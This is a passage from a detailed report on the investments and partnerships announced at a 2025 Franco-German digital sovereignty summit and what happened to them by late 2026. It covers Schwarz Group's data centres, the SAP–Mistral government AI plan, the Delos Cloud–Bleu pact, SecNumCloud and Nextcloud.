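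The Rostock announcement includes work for the public administration. Before the end of 2026, the state wants to introduce digital building permits on STACKIT and provide teachers with openDesk, an open-source office package. These projects are small compared with 5.6 billion euros, but they make the state a customer as well as a source of subsidies. In November 2026 the group said it would keep expanding its data centres in Germany, according to *Schwarz-Gruppe baut Rechenzentren in Deutschland aus* (2026).

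### The bid for an EU gigafactory

In its press release on Lübbenau, Schwarz Digits presented the site as proof that Germany was a good location for the EU's gigafactories. At the summit, Schumann said his company had teamed up with Deutsche Telekom "to bring the Gigafactory to Germany". When journalists asked a few weeks later, a Telekom spokeswoman would confirm only her own company's interest, according to heise's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*. The investment firm Brookfield was under discussion as a financier.

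By July 2026, a plan for the big German technology companies to bid together had failed, partly because SAP and Siemens held back, according to the dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Schwarz Digits and Telekom were now competing with each other. Schumann's remark illustrates how little a partnership may mean when only one partner has announced it.

The EU opened the tender on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven gigafactories in two classes:

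- Up to four projects can each receive as much as 500 million euros from the EU, 100 million in a first phase and 400 million in a second. They need at least three times the processor capacity of Europe's most powerful existing AI centre.
- Up to three larger projects can each receive as much as 1 billion euros, 200 million in the first phase and 800 million in the second. They need four times that capacity.

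The EU would contribute 5 billion euros if it paid the maximum to all seven projects. Member states have to add national money, and the programme's public total is up to 10 billion, so a project in the larger class could receive about 2 billion euros in public funding. Stan reported in July that only about 1 billion of the programme's 30 billion was committed, which is also what the first phase would cost the EU for all seven projects.

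The public money is meant to buy computing time (Stan 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). This would give Schwarz the kind of anchor customer it has asked for. The company announced Lübbenau as a project without government funding, but a successful bid with this site would bring in public money. The EU could then count Schwarz's spending, which already appears in other totals, towards the 20 billion euros it expects from private investors.

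Lübbenau would qualify as a gigafactory only when complete. Stan put the size of a gigafactory at 100,000 advanced chips or more, and Schwarz plans to install up to 100,000. If 100,000 chips is four times the capacity of today's largest centre, the smaller class would require about 75,000. If Schwarz distributes the GPUs evenly, three of the six modules would hold at most 50,000, too few for either class.

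Bids for Lot 2 of the tender were due by 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body in charge, extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because some member states had not completed their budget procedures. Schwarz does not appear to have announced a bid by early December 2026, but it may still be able to take part in Lot 1. It will also have competition from outside Germany, as Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan to bid with linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

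### Quantum technology

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas each bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. Qubits can also be linked so that measuring one affects what can be expected of another. A quantum program manipulates the qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones become more likely, and a measurement at the end produces ordinary bits. This should take far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer for some problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking common forms of encryption. Quantum computers have no known advantage for most everyday computing, and errors are still the main obstacle because qubits are easily disturbed.

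The French companies Pasqal and Quandela use different kinds of qubits. Pasqal uses single atoms, which it holds in a vacuum with laser beams. Further laser pulses change the atoms' states and make neighbouring atoms interact. Quandela uses single particles of light, or photons, which it sends through optical circuits to detectors. Atoms can stay in place and keep their state for a comparatively long time, but operations on them are slow. Photons are fast and can travel through glass fibre, which makes it easier to connect several machines. But they hardly interact with one another, which makes some calculations difficult, and they are easily lost on the way.

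Both companies exhibited at the summit. BMDS placed them in a glass pavilion for start-ups, with quantum technology prototypes next to exhibits from the robotics and defence companies ARX Robotics and Helsing. Q.ANT, a German company whose name suggests quantum computing, was in the pavilion for data centres and green IT, where the subject was computing with light.

No named sum matches the quantum part of the German government sources' forecast. None of the three disclosed amounts that account for Merz's total is described as a quantum investment, and BMDS listed the exhibitors without mentioning an investment or a contract. A smaller agreement may still exist, perhaps without a published price.

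A quantum deal between German and French companies would have suited the summit, because European companies can buy quantum computers from manufacturers in France but have to buy GPUs from suppliers outside Europe. Quantum computers cannot yet train large AI models, so buying one would not reduce the need for GPUs in Lübbenau.

In July 2026, Germany and France said they want to expand their cooperation in key technologies, including AI, space travel, nuclear fusion and quantum technology, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutschland und Frankreich stärken Technologiebündnis* (2026). The governments' declaration of intent does not commit Pasqal, Quandela or any German company to an investment. It came eight months after the summit, so it cannot be the announcement that officials had promised for Berlin.

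## The SAP and Mistral AI project with the French and German governments

At the summit, SAP and Mistral AI announced an expansion of their commercial partnership, under which SAP offers Mistral's language models to its customers. Separately, the French and German governments announced that they intended to set up a partnership with both companies to bring AI into public administration. The two announcements are easy to confuse because they involved the same companies on the same day, and all sides called the result "sovereign". A year later, SAP and Mistral were still working together, but the German government had signed no binding agreement with them.

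### What SAP and Mistral agreed with each other

SAP's main product is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which organisations use to manage their finances, purchasing and staff. It stores orders, invoices and payrolls as structured records. If a language model is added, employees can ask about these records in ordinary sentences and have the system draft letters.

SAP announced the expanded partnership alongside agreements with the French cloud provider Bleu and the consultancy Capgemini. It planned to build two Mistral products into AI Foundation, the part of its platform where customers develop AI applications. These were Le Chat, a chat assistant, and Mistral AI Studio, a toolkit for building AI agents. Agents use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a file, filling in a form and sending it on.

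In a typical system of this kind, a purchasing manager might ask which suppliers have delivered late this year. SAP's software finds the records the manager is allowed to see and passes them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer, and the software displays it with links to the orders. If the model runs in a data centre SAP operates in Europe, the records do not have to pass through an American cloud provider.

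The companies also wanted to work together on applications for individual industries. Part of the offer was for public services and regulated sectors, "starting in Germany". In a question-and-answer page on the deal, SAP said that both companies would sell jointly where they saw an opportunity.

Some of this continued older work, as SAP had introduced locally hosted AI in 2024 and called the new deal an expansion. SAP gave no price, duration or minimum purchase. The press release includes a figure of more than 20 billion euros, but that is for all of SAP's sovereign cloud and AI work, and SAP did not say how much of it, if any, would go to Mistral.

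SAP advertised the result as Europe's first full sovereign AI "stack", meaning all the layers a computing service needs, from the chips to the screen. The claim is plausible for the software, but SAP depends on American GPUs, as the Schwarz Group does in Lübbenau.

By April 2026 the partnership had reported results. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* (2026) lists Swiss Federal Railways among the organisations that SAP serves with the models, and reports an 80 percent reduction in repetitive support queries. This figure comes from a supplier's advertising and covers only repetitive queries. If these made up a third of all queries, support staff would receive about 27 percent fewer in total. The railways belong to the Swiss state, so a public body was using the models, though not one in France or Germany.

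### What the governments planned

The French and German governments announced their "intention to establish a strategic public-private partnership" with SAP and Mistral AI in a joint press release, *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), dated Berlin, 18 November. The planned work has four parts: an ERP platform with built-in AI, automated financial work, AI agents for officials and citizens, and joint training and labs.

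A hypothetical public authority can illustrate what these would do in an office. It pays homeowners 30 percent of the cost of a new heat pump and has 50 million euros a year to do so.

The ERP platform would hold the authority's budget. When the authority approves a homeowner's quote for 28,000 euros, the system reserves 8,400 euros. With AI built in, an official could ask how much money is left for the year without waiting for the finance department to prepare a report. The French state already keeps its accounts in Chorus, a system that runs on SAP software, and the German armed forces also use SAP.

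The automated financial work would start when the installer's invoice arrives. The governments gave invoice classification and audit checks as examples of this work. The software would read the invoice, assign it to the right budget line and compare it with the approved quote. If the invoice also came to 28,000 euros but included 2,000 for repaving the drive, only 26,000 euros would qualify. The grant would fall to 7,800 euros, and the system would propose that the official release the remaining 600 for other applicants.

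Agents would help both applicants and officials. The homeowner could ask an agent on the authority's website whether the house qualifies and how to fill in the form. The official's agent would check the file against the rules and draft the decision. The governments also wanted agents to simulate scenarios and help justify budgets. For instance, an agent could calculate that, with an average eligible cost of 25,000 euros, the 50 million euros would pay for about 6,700 grants at 30 percent, or 8,000 if the authority lowered the rate to 25 percent.

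The arithmetic is simple, but the model also has to find the right figures and apply the right version of the rules. Language models sometimes write convincing but false sentences. A homeowner who gets too little can object, and the authority then has to give reasons. German law allows fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion, so an official would still have to decide many cases.

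Officials need training for this, and training was the last part of the plan. Joint labs would combine AI and ERP, and the governments wanted the systems to be explainable, auditable and traceable. In a lab, the heat pump authority could run the invoice software on a thousand old files and compare its proposals with officials' decisions. For each new case, the authority would need a log of the invoice lines and rules that the software had used.

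The four parts differed in difficulty. Companies have used software to read invoices for years, so the financial work could probably have started soon. A joint ERP platform for two states with different budget laws is a much bigger task, and an agent that wrongly tells people they have no claim to a benefit can do real harm.

### The board, the timetable and the missing sum

A Franco-German board, chaired by the responsible ministers of both countries, was to steer the project. The board would coordinate SAP's and Mistral's contributions and keep the work in line with national and European aims. The partnership was to stay open to other European providers, according to BMDS.

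The governments called it an "EDIC Board". An EDIC, or European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, is a legal structure that EU states use to run digital projects together. It needs at least three member states, so France and Germany would have had to recruit a third country or attach the board to a larger consortium. The press release does not specify which they planned.

Ministers can settle disputes that officials cannot, such as which country's accounting rules the software should follow. But ministers meet rarely and change office often, so someone below them would have had to run the project day to day, and the governments did not name anyone.

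The four parties had about seven months to negotiate the binding framework agreement, which was due by mid-2026. Administrations were to introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030, so the earliest would have had to start within half a year of the agreement's signing.

The governments did not announce a sum and left the financing to be settled in the framework agreement. Because the administrations would have been the customers, any sum would presumably have been revenue for SAP and Mistral rather than an investment by the two companies.

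### What readers could expect in November 2025

The French ministers said the two states would lead the project. David Amiel, the minister delegate for the civil service and state reform, called it an "unprecedented French and German-led public-private partnership" and hoped to promote such products across Europe through public procurement. He said more than 80 percent of the digital tools "we rely on" come from outside Europe or are under outside control, but did not specify whose tools he meant.

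Wildberger's statement was less enthusiastic than the French ones. He wrote that Germany wanted to rely on European solutions and therefore welcomed "the partnership between SAP and Mistral". He may only have been brief, but read literally, he was welcoming a deal between two companies. His wording fits what the German government did over the following year better than the French statements do.

The day after the summit, the news service MLex summarised the announcement in *Mistral AI, SAP team up with France and Germany* (2025). It reported that the companies "are to help" the two states under a new partnership, with a binding agreement expected in the next year and projects to follow from 2026 to 2030. The summary dropped the word "intention", but it was still a fair reading because the governments had written that the parties *will* sign and that applications *will* come into use.

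The press release does not mention that the German government had signed, or was about to sign, a letter of intent with the companies, so readers could not compare the announcement with the letter.

### From delay to denial

The four parties did not conclude a framework agreement by mid-2026, and the news magazine Der Spiegel reported in late September that they still had not done so. On 9 October, the newspaper Die Welt reported that the German government had confirmed its withdrawal from the project, which the newspaper called a striking change of course.

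The Chinese newspaper Global Times retold both reports on its website, 环球网, in *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026). It reported that a German government spokesperson said the federal government currently had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would now develop the planned cooperation independently. Die Welt concluded that the framework agreement was on hold.

The news spread quickly in the German technology press, sometimes in stronger words. Gerke titled his Hardwareluxx article *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* ("framework contract off the table"). According to Global Times, the site IT Boltwise wrote that digital sovereignty was under pressure. That is a large conclusion to draw from one unsigned agreement, but the governments had encouraged it by presenting the project as a strategic move.

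The digital ministry then contradicted the reports. On 14 October, heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) described the ministry's position that there was no withdrawal, the cooperation was continuing unchanged, and the federal government still relied on European AI. The Global Times article, published less than a day later, covered the reported withdrawal but not the ministry's denial.

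On 3 December 2026, the German parliament's news service reported the government's answer that it had concluded no binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP (Deutscher Bundestag, *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP*, 2026). The government had only signed a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore closer cooperation.

### How the German statements fit together

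| Reported | Speaker | On the cooperation | On buying or signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 9 October 2026 | government spokesperson | the companies will develop it independently | no plans at present to buy from Mistral |
| 14 October 2026 | digital ministry | no withdrawal, continues unchanged | the federal government still relies on European AI |
| 3 December 2026 | government, in its answer to parliament | the letter of intent was meant to explore closer cooperation | no binding framework agreement |

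"No withdrawal" and "no binding agreement" can both be true, because the German government had never concluded a contract from which it could withdraw. The letter of intent only concerned exploring what might be possible, which can continue for years without an order. If officials were still talking to the companies in October, the ministry could truthfully call the cooperation unchanged.

The ministry may also have meant a different cooperation from the one in the press reports. SAP and Mistral were still developing and selling products together, and their intended customers included German authorities. If "the project" meant this commercial partnership, there had been no withdrawal.

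The spokesperson's remark that the companies would *now* develop the cooperation independently is hard to reconcile with the plan that the governments had published. In November 2025, ministers were to steer the work through their own board, which would have nothing to steer if SAP and Mistral carried on alone. The letter of intent may be "unchanged", but the governments' plan can hardly be.

The answer to parliament deserves the most weight of the three statements. The German government has a constitutional duty to answer parliament's questions truthfully, and its officials check such answers more carefully than replies to journalists. According to the answer, the press's term "withdrawal" was legally inaccurate because Germany had never made a commitment. Der Spiegel and Die Welt were still close to the truth, since the deadline had passed without an agreement and the government was not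 planning to buy.

The public learned this much about what Germany had signed only a year later, from the government's answer to parliament. According to the press release, there would be a binding agreement by a set date and applications in public offices, but the government told parliament that the letter of intent was meant to find out whether closer cooperation was possible.

### Why no agreement came about

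Neither the German government nor Mistral explained why the agreement had stalled, and SAP declined to comment on the talks, according to Global Times. The reported reasons are therefore the press's interpretation.

One is competition. Die Welt pointed out that the German AI company Aleph Alpha had merged with the Canadian company Cohere, which gave Germany's public sector another supplier of AI marketed as sovereign. A government with a choice of suppliers has less reason to commit to one. But the partnership was supposed to be open to additional European providers, so a new competitor could in principle have joined it. SAP evidently sees no need to choose between Cohere and Mistral, since its *EU AI Cloud* page presents both as featured partners.

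Mistral would have been the easier choice on ownership because it is French. A group led from Canada would have to rely on the exception for trusted partner countries in the Franco-German definition of June 2026.

The other explanation in the press is that Mistral's models are not good enough. Christian Kroll, the head of the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said his company was leaving Mistral a few months after switching to it from OpenAI, because the available models were a year behind the competition. He was turning to open models, including the Chinese Qwen, Kimi and GLM. In early October, Mistral released a new model, Large 4, which did well on some tasks but overall remained behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

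This may have influenced the government, but there is little evidence that it did. Ecosia is only one customer, and its search engine has to answer questions about almost anything. An authority can sort invoices with a weaker model if it is reliable and runs where the authority wants it to. The parties had also missed their deadline before Large 4 came out. A lag of a year matters more for the agents that were meant to prepare decisions and advise citizens, because they have to handle unusual cases.

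Mistral still raised 3 billion euros in September 2026, the month of Der Spiegel's report, in a round led by the South Korean electronics company Samsung. The round valued Mistral at more than 21 billion euros, nearly double its valuation a year earlier, according to the AFP report *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* in Euractiv. Investors can be wrong about a company's technology, but they clearly did not think Mistral's future depended on a contract with Berlin.

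Procurement law may have been a further obstacle, though no official has given it as a reason. Central governments in the EU generally have to put contracts worth more than about 140,000 euros out to tender, with exceptions such as some research and goods that only one supplier can provide. France and Germany had named SAP and Mistral as partners before holding any tender, so a binding agreement on financing and scope would have needed either an exception or a tender that the two companies might have lost. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha would have made the single-supplier exception harder to use, because it weakened any argument that only Mistral could do the job.

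Politico Europe reported in October, according to Global Times, that European politicians and technology executives were shifting their focus from building the most advanced models to using AI, even if it was not European. That shift would make a showcase with a European model less urgent, but it does not explain why negotiators had missed a deadline several months earlier.

### The AI platform that Berlin did buy

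In May 2026, after a tender, Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) chose Deutsche Telekom and SAP to build a sovereign AI platform for the federal administration. *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*, a Deutsche Telekom announcement by Langkamp, lists document processing, knowledge management and text summaries as the first applications. The platform is also meant to speed up planning and approval procedures.

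The contract is worth up to 250 million euros, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*. The government may spend much less. Cornelißen also warns against confusing it with the cloud contract of the association GovTech Deutschland, which is also worth up to 250 million euros but has a different client and different winners.

The platform overlaps with the November 2025 plan, especially with the agents that were to help officials read files and draft texts. By the time the framework agreement was due, BMDS had already found a supplier for part of what SAP and Mistral were supposed to provide, and SAP was on the winning team. That may have made the joint project less urgent, but there is no evidence that one decision led to the other. The platform would not replace the joint ERP system, the largest item in the plan.

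The government bought the platform through a tender, in which it described what it wanted, compared bids and chose a winner. Google and the German IT company adesso lodged complaints against the award and later withdrew them. Since two companies objected even after a tender, BMDS could have expected more trouble if it had awarded the contract without one.

German ministries may still use Mistral's models, even though the spokesperson said the government had no plans to buy from Mistral. SAP sells the models through its own platform, so an authority with an SAP contract could use them without buying from Mistral directly.

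### France and the two companies since October

France had given the project more political support than Germany had. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, had called it "not just a technological upgrade" but a strategic shift. France does not seem to have commented publicly on the German reports of October 2026 or announced that it would go ahead alone. Speaking about Europe in general, Le Hénanff has told the New York Times that complete autonomy in digital services is not feasible at this stage.

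The answer to the Bundestag covers Germany's commitments, not what France may have signed. An agreement between the four parties, however, requires Germany. France could still sign a contract with SAP and Mistral for its own administration. It would then have the software but not the joint platform, and the two companies would have one state as a customer instead of the two they had hoped for.

SAP told the press that its work with Mistral continues as before. This is credible, because the companies had a commercial partnership before the summit and could sell their joint products without a framework agreement with any government. In October it was still unclear whether the German government would return to the joint project in a different form. The letter of intent would allow another attempt but not require one.

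## Cloud and office software from SAP, Bleu, Capgemini and Nextcloud

At the summit, SAP announced deals with Mistral AI and two other French companies, the cloud provider Bleu and the consultancy Capgemini. SAP named no sum for the Bleu and Capgemini deals, so it is unclear how much, if anything, they contribute to Merz's 12 billion euros. Nextcloud did name a sum for its plan, 250 million euros, but it had published the plan almost two weeks before the summit.

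### Two national clouds with Microsoft software

Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, offers German public authorities Microsoft's office programs and services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. These run in data centres in Germany that are separate from the ones Microsoft runs for authorities that rent from it directly. Microsoft supplies the technology, the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) tests and approves it, and the IT company Arvato Systems operates the platform, according to Arvato Systems' *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025). Delos Cloud offers only some of Microsoft's cloud services.

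Bleu does much the same in France. Capgemini and the telecoms group Orange founded it in January 2024 and each own half, according to Orange Business, Orange's arm for corporate customers. Bleu may serve more kinds of customers than Delos Cloud, which concentrates on public administration.

Officials who use Word or Teams will hardly notice the difference. Their documents, however, are stored on servers that a German or French company controls, and American authorities cannot simply order Microsoft to hand over the documents.

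*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu opened for general use in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. One of its first large customers is Orange Business, whose parent company co-owns Bleu. Orange Business is moving 70 percent of its own IT to Bleu but keeping critical data on Cloud Avenue, another of its clouds, according to Converge Digest. This is probably because Cloud Avenue already had a French security certificate that Bleu was still waiting for.

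### What Bleu and Delos Cloud promised each other

Kerkmann and Bomke describe the crisis agreement as one between SAP and Bleu, but according to SAP (2025), its subsidiary Delos Cloud signed the "mutual assistance commitment" with Bleu. The two companies want to help each other in large emergencies, such as a cyberattack or a military conflict. They plan to work across the border to detect, analyse and fend off attacks and to repair the damage.

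The partners left the practical details for later. SAP told Kerkmann and Bomke that a joint situation centre or backup copies of data at the partner's site were conceivable. Six days after the summit, Arvato Systems wrote that the cooperation's organisation and technology were still unclear. Arvato earns money from Delos Cloud and so had reason to praise the agreement, which makes its doubts somewhat more credible.

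Neither company seems to have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell how many specialists each side must send, how quickly, or what happens if one side doesn't help.

### An attack on one of the two clouds

If attackers broke into Delos Cloud and began encrypting a German ministry's files, Delos Cloud's analysts could identify the program the attackers used and the addresses it contacts. They could then send both to Bleu, whose staff would search their own systems for the same traces. Sharing this information is probably the most useful thing the agreement can achieve. It takes few resources, and because both clouds run on the same Microsoft technology, each company's staff will recognize an attack on the other. Arvato expects the greatest benefit if the two platforms exchange such warnings automatically, which would require the companies to build the connection before an attack.

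Bleu could also lend specialists. They would know the software, but they would need security clearance and access rights for a system that holds German government data. If the companies start the paperwork on Friday evening, the specialists may not be able to do much before the middle of next week.

Restoring the files is harder. If Bleu holds a backup that the attackers could not reach, Delos Cloud can copy it back. For a ministry with 500 terabytes of data, this would take more than four and a half days over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, even at full speed. A backup in France would also conflict with the advertising of adesso, an IT company that markets Delos Cloud, which says customer data "remains exclusively on German soil". Delos Cloud could encrypt the copies and keep the keys in Germany, but the data would still be in France.

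Bleu can help least if the attackers used an unknown flaw in Microsoft's software, because Bleu would have the same flaw. Its staff would be busy protecting their own customers while both companies waited for Microsoft to fix it. The ministry also could not move to Bleu for a few weeks unless Bleu kept servers free for it, and nobody at the summit said who would pay for those servers.

### If Microsoft can no longer deliver

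If Washington ordered sanctions, Bleu could not replace Microsoft for Delos Cloud, because Bleu also gets its software from Microsoft. Delos Cloud signed a separate agreement with Microsoft for this case and announced it together with the Bleu agreement, describing them as two partnerships (Delos Cloud, 2025).

The agreement applies if a government outside Europe restricts Microsoft's services for certain European customers. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reported that Delos Cloud gained the legal right to use the necessary Microsoft code in that situation. Delos Cloud would take over the affected customers' work, according to ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP*.

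The document is a memorandum of understanding, a label that companies often use for statements of intent, but the agreement is firmer than that if Delos Cloud already holds the rights. The time a move takes is a bigger difficulty. Arvato Systems called a full move to Delos Cloud complex and slow, and thought it unlikely to work unless the customer's existing systems stayed available for long enough. Some customers would also find that Delos Cloud lacks services they use. The agreement is most useful to authorities that already use Delos Cloud or have prepared to move there, and would help very little if an authority started planning only on the day of the sanctions.

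### How much dependence on Microsoft remains

Critics object that a public authority using Delos Cloud or Bleu still depends on Microsoft for licences and updates. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) wrote that even co-founders of Delos Cloud had admitted it could run independently of Microsoft for only a few months in a conflict. This limit is plausible because office and cloud software needs regular security fixes. An operator with a copy of the code can write some of them itself, but it would be maintaining a product that many thousands of Microsoft engineers built.

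The providers reply that they have separated the software from its maker. According to adesso, Delos Cloud controls the telemetry (the usage data that programs send back to their manufacturer) and keeps its operations physically separate from Microsoft's. SAP speaks of "deploying some of the best available technologies on European terms". Officials also keep the programs they know, and authorities do not have to convert millions of old documents.

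This reply is convincing about who can read the data. It is partly convincing about a sudden cut-off, since having a few months to adapt is much better than having a day. It fails on price, because Microsoft can charge Delos Cloud and Bleu more for licences, and they will have to pass the increase on to their customers.

What a public body gains from moving to Delos Cloud also depends on what it used before. A city that moves from Microsoft's public cloud gains control. But in 2024, the German government told the Bundestag that federal offices ran Microsoft's office programs almost entirely on their own machines and did not use its cloud services. A federal office that moves from its own servers to Delos Cloud gets newer software but also adds an intermediary, and it is hard to see how that makes it more independent of Microsoft.

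The few months help only if authorities have an alternative to switch to when that time runs out, which is an argument for paying for one now, even if most officials keep using Word.

### SAP and Capgemini

SAP and Capgemini announced at the summit that they "will sign" a cooperation agreement and launch a "Sovereign Technology Partnership". The two companies had worked together before, and Capgemini helps organisations install SAP's software, move their data into it and adapt it. The new partnership was to extend such services to sovereign clouds and AI agents, especially for the public sector and regulated industries. SAP gave no sum, duration or signing date.

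This kind of deal mostly coordinates the partners' sales. When a hospital group moves its accounts to SAP's cloud, for example, SAP earns the software fee and Capgemini earns the migration fee. If the group chooses Bleu as the host, Capgemini also earns money as Bleu's co-owner.

The partnership between SAP and Capgemini is not exclusive. In February 2026, Capgemini announced a partnership with Microsoft under which customers can use Microsoft's own sovereign clouds or national ones such as Bleu (Capgemini, 2026). SAP made the French IT company Atos a sovereign cloud partner in September (Atos, 2026), and Sopra Steria, another competitor of Capgemini, announced the same status in October. This is good for customers, who can compare offers, but it leaves little to distinguish the partnership announced in Berlin.

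### SecNumCloud and SAP's timetable in France

SecNumCloud is a security certificate from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A provider must show, among other things, that it isolates its networks, controls access, protects its buildings and can trace every action in the system, as described in ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*. The current version, 3.2, also has rules against foreign influence. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may own no more than 24 percent individually and 39 percent together.

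ANSSI grants the certificate to individual services, not to whole companies. Free Pro, the business branch of the French telecoms group Iliad, needed more than two years to get it for one private cloud product, according to Boero (2026), in *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*. The certificate is worth the effort because, as Orange explains, the French state accepts only certified services as a "trusted cloud". Germany has a technical standard for cloud security, the BSI's C5, but failing to meet it has no comparable political consequences, according to cloudmagazin.

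SecNumCloud certification does not require European software. S3NS, a cloud provider that the French defence company Thales set up with Google Cloud, has the certificate for a platform built on Google's technology. The certificate is therefore good evidence about who owns and runs a cloud and who can access its data, but weak evidence about whether the cloud could keep running without its American supplier.

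SAP launched its sovereign cloud in France on Bleu on 19 March 2026. SAP (2026) called its framework "aligned" with French rules, including SecNumCloud, which does not mean it was certified. *SAP Sovereign Cloud France* (Chizhik, 2026) presented the service as certified in its introduction but then stated that Bleu was still aiming for certification. Orange had hoped Bleu would get the certificate in the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether Bleu had it when it opened for general use in October.

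On 28 April 2026, SAP (2026) announced it would also offer a private version of its ERP software on S3NS by the second half of the year. The two deals gave SAP one French host that uses Microsoft technology and another that uses Google technology.

According to *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026), published in October by the French trade publication LeMagIT, SAP's full range will not be available in SecNumCloud-certified environments until 2029. Besides its core ERP system, SAP sells separate cloud programs for tasks such as purchasing, recruiting and travel expenses. A French ministry with sensitive data may therefore be able to run its accounts in a certified cloud years before it can run all the other programs there. The joint project with Mistral AI, which was to reach public offices between 2026 and 2030, would probably have met the same obstacle in France.

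LeMagIT's *Comment Arquus prépare le déploiement de son ERP sur un cloud souverain* reported that the French military vehicle maker Arquus wanted its ERP system in a SecNumCloud environment and could not wait for S3NS or Bleu. It chose to run SAP's software on OVHcloud servers, with production due to start in January 2027. SAP's core product can therefore run on a French cloud without Microsoft or Google technology underneath, at least for a customer willing to organise the project itself with outside help.

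### Nextcloud's 250 million euros

Nextcloud's software lets users store and edit documents, chat, hold video meetings and manage calendars, so it competes with the Microsoft package that Delos Cloud and Bleu offer. On 5 November 2025, before that month's summit, the company announced that it would invest more than 250 million euros by 2030 (Weissthaner, 2025, *Sovereignty 2030*).

The money is for developers, AI research, partner companies, public education and volunteers who contribute to the code. Nextcloud said in a blog post that it would spend more of it on "brain power" than on infrastructure and wanted to hire hundreds of developers. Paying salaries is the main way a software company improves its product, although it is unusual for a summit announcement to call them an investment.

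Nextcloud already spends "tens of millions" of euros a year on research and development, so much of its pledge of "more than 250 million" may not be new money. But the whole pledge could be additional if development spending grows with the workforce. Nextcloud wants seven times as many employees within five years, or growth of about 48 percent a year. If it spends 20 million euros on development now, spending that grows at the same rate would total about 372 million over the five years, compared with 100 million without growth. The difference of 272 million is close to the pledge.

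Nextcloud is profitable and wants to manage without venture capital or other outside funding, so the plan depends on growth and the pledge is best read as a growth forecast. Its bookings, the value of the orders it wins, have historically risen by 50 to 70 percent a year. At 50 percent, they would be about 7.6 times as high after five years, enough to support seven times the staff. At 25 percent, they would only triple, and Nextcloud would have to scale back the plan.

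Open source code matters to a public buyer because it makes the buyer less dependent on the company that sells the program. A city can run Nextcloud on its own server or rent it from a provider, and it can switch providers without changing programs. It can also have experts check the code for security holes. If Nextcloud were sold to an American company or went bankrupt, another firm could legally continue with the existing code, but the city would have to find a firm with enough people who understand it. A city leaving Microsoft would also have to retrain staff and convert documents.

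German public offices have begun to try such software. Merz said at the summit that parts of his Chancellery already used openDesk, a package of open-source programs that includes Nextcloud for file storage, heise online reported. Nextcloud needs orders from public buyers to reach its forecast.

### Applying the June 2026 criteria

Germany and France's common definition of digital sovereignty has six dimensions. It came out after the summit, but it is a reasonable test because the governments wrote it with decisions of this kind in mind. The ratings below are one interpretation of the criteria, not an official assessment.

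| Dimension | Delos Cloud and Bleu | Nextcloud on a European host |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing one's own conditions | strong, with German and French owners | strong, with a German maker owned by its employees |
| Designing and using technology | mixed, as Europeans run what Microsoft designs | strong, as users can help to develop the code |
| Creating value in the EU | mixed, as licence fees go to Microsoft | strong |
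| Protecting data | strong | depends on the host |
| Changing supplier | weak | strong for the host, harder for the program |
| Resilient infrastructure | mixed, with European sites and American software | depends on the host |

The paper allows strengths in one dimension to make up for weaknesses in another, "depending on the context", but gives no weights, so two ministries could reach opposite results and both say they had followed it. If one ministry awards two points for strong, one for mixed and none for weak, and requires half of the possible points, Delos Cloud and Bleu pass with 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. If another uses the same scoring but gives triple weight to the ability to change supplier, they fail with 7 out of 16, or 44 percent.

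Fermigier (2026), in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, made this objection on the day the governments published the joint paper. He co-chairs CNLL, the association of French open-source companies, and argued that the offsetting rule lets Bleu and S3NS pass because a good economic score makes up for their legal dependence. His conclusion is right, but Bleu passes for the opposite reason. Its French owners give it a strong legal position, which makes up for an economic score lowered by its payments to Microsoft. Fermigier also wanted public bodies to buy support from European software makers separately from installation work, so that large IT service companies do not keep most of the money. This would benefit companies like Nextcloud.

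The German internet industry association eco (2026) took the opposite view and warned against blanket rules on a provider's country of origin. It wants buyers to judge providers by whether they meet specific requirements. This is a fair point about data protection, which a buyer can test, but it is less persuasive about cut-offs, because that risk depends on which country's government can order one.

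The paper asks for stricter requirements where the risk is higher, so a ministry could accept Delos Cloud for routine letters and insist on replaceable software for its crisis communications. BMDS also announced that companies in a Franco-German forum would draw up a joint catalogue of sovereign digital solutions. They will have to decide whether to include Delos Cloud and Bleu.

### The ESTIA alliance

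At the summit, twelve European companies announced the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance (ESTIA), which wants stricter and binding rules. It includes Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, OVHcloud and Schwarz Digits, according to Sopra Steria, which is also a founder. SAP and Capgemini are not on the list. Dassault Systèmes, another founder, said the formal launch would follow in 2026.

ESTIA is a lobbying alliance, and its founders announced no investment alongside it. They want the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act to include a definition of sovereign cloud that requires European control, data storage in Europe and protection from foreign laws. They also want public buyers to prefer European providers. The founders sell such services and would profit from both rules, but their demands match what Macron called for on the same day.

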